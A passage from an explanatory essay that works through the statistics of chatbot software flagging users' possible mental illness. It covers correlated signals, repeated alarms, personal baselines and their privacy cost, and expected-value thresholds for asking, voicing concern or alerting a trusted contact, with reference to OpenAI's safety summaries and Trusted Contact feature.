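Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group, and often they won't be. A nurse on a quiet night shift may send a chatbot a hundred fragments at three in the morning, and their form, time and volume would all look suspicious for the same harmless reason. Software that counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the chance that its alarm was right.

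The content of a message is more useful than its form. Suppose a user mentions not having slept for four nights, and this alone raises the probability of illness to 10%. If the user's writing is also disorganised, and disorganised writing has a modest likelihood ratio of 4, the probability rises to 31%. Form can therefore help when content is already worrying, although the chatbot would already have a reason to respond.

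OpenAI already combines signals from the content of conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier conversations for use in rare, high-risk situations. In the company's tests that each spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The system doesn't yet cover psychosis, and the tests didn't measure how many ordinary users it would wrongly flag.

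### Repeated alarms

An alarm that recurs week after week would be more convincing than a single one if the software's errors were independent from week to week. With 99% specificity, each alarm would multiply the odds of illness by 80, so a second alarm would raise the probability from 5.3% to 82%. Even with 80% specificity, six alarms in a row would raise it to 74%.

But most causes of false alarms persist. Someone who writes in a dialect or leaves out context this week will probably do the same next week. Suppose the software flags 80% of the flagged users who are ill again the following week, along with half of those who aren't. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and the probability of illness rises from 5.3% to 8.2%.

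Having a model read the same text several times has the same weakness. *Beyond Simulations* had a language model judge each session four times and counted a session as positive if at least three runs flagged it. This reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Frequent checks also create more chances for false alarms. If software wrongly flags a random 1% of healthy users each week, about 41% of them will get at least one false alarm in a year. A developer who wants to treat repeated alarms as evidence should therefore require several within a fixed period and test how often healthy users reach that number.

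### What a personal baseline needs

A personal baseline removes some of the errors that repeat. Software can measure a change in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much the user's scores normally vary:

z = (current score − average past score) / standard deviation of past scores

Suppose a user's weekly coherence scores average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.15 gives a z of −3. If scores followed a bell curve, a healthy user would score that low in about 0.13% of weeks, so specificity would be almost 99.9%. Healthy users probably score that low more often than a bell curve predicts, and nobody knows how many people's typing changes this much when they become ill.

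The software needs a baseline of past scores before it can make the comparison, and new users don't have one. An average of four scores is uncertain by half a standard deviation, and an average of 25 by a fifth. Someone who is already ill when they sign up will have a baseline that makes illness look normal. If the software updates the baseline every week, a slow decline over several months may never stand out. If it never updates the baseline, it may flag someone who has simply started a new job or begun writing in another language.

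A developer could delete the text and keep only the average, the standard deviation and the number of scores. But new software may score the same text differently, so after an upgrade the developer would have to start the record again or rescore old messages, which it could do only if it had kept them. Either way, the developer would hold a running record of each user's apparent mental state, which European courts would probably treat as health data.

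A baseline therefore requires much more surveillance than OpenAI's safety summaries, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. Software would have to score everyone's ordinary messages, since no one can know in advance who will become ill. That is a good reason to offer baselines only to people who ask for them, such as those who have had a manic episode. Illness is also much more common in that group, so a larger share of the alarms would be right.

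### When acting is worth it

An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong, provided that acting does a lot of good when it is right and little harm when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, B the benefit of acting if it is right, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

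p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit equals the cost, the probability must exceed 50%. If the benefit is nine times the cost, 10% is enough.

The values in the next table are illustrative. One unit is the annoyance of answering an unnecessary question. The last column assumes 1,000 alarms at 99% specificity, of which 53 would be right.

| Response | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Probability needed | Net result of 1,000 alarms |
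|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clarifying question | 50 | 1 | 2% | +1,703 |
| Voiced concern | 200 | 20 | 9% | −8,340 |
| Alert to another person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | −894,000 |

The same 5.3% probability justifies asking what the user meant, but not voicing concern or alerting anyone. At 99.9% specificity, the probability is 36%, which would justify voicing concern but not alerting anyone. At 80% specificity, an alarm doesn't justify any of these responses.

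A chatbot can often ask a clarifying question without any alarm, however, because an ambiguous message is reason enough.

The probability needed to justify voicing concern depends heavily on the values chosen. Someone who thinks that a timely remark could prevent a suicide may put its benefit at 1,000 instead of 200, which lowers the probability needed to 2%. But B must be the average benefit across all the ill users the software flags, including those who ignore the remark or were already getting help. If one in 20 of them gets treatment because of the remark, B is a twentieth of what the treatment is worth. At 5.3%, voicing concern is worthwhile if the benefit is at least 18 times the harm of a false alarm. At 0.28%, the benefit must be about 357 times that harm, which seems implausible for a remark that many people would resent or ignore.

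A single threshold can also hide a difference between groups. If a developer decides that a 4% chance of being right is enough to voice concern, alarms about most users in the dialect example meet that threshold, at 5.3%, but alarms about dialect speakers do not, at 2.7%. The developer would then be treating dialect speakers in a way its own reasoning does not support.

### Alerting another person

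Adults who use ChatGPT can already nominate a friend, relative or carer as a trusted contact, who must accept the role (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a short notice, which gives the general reason but no chat details. OpenAI admits that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through.

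These choices fit the formula. Consent, a warning to the user and a notice without details all reduce the harm from a mistake. Human review and the use of explicit content make an alert more likely to be right. An automatic alert to a relative because of disorganised writing would have none of these advantages.

A developer could add human review to alarms based on form. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, then at 99% specificity the probability that a confirmed alarm is right would be about 50%, up from 5.3% without review. That is barely enough for an alert under the illustrative values. But reviewers would be reading the same text as the software and might make the same mistakes. The clinicians in the 1974 experiment did badly when they had only writing samples.

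Reviewing about 8.4 million alarms a week, at five minutes each, would also take around 17,600 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already could not keep up with disturbing messages. If reviewers also had to read spreadsheet fragments and surreal poems, they would take longer to reach someone who had written plainly about wanting to die.
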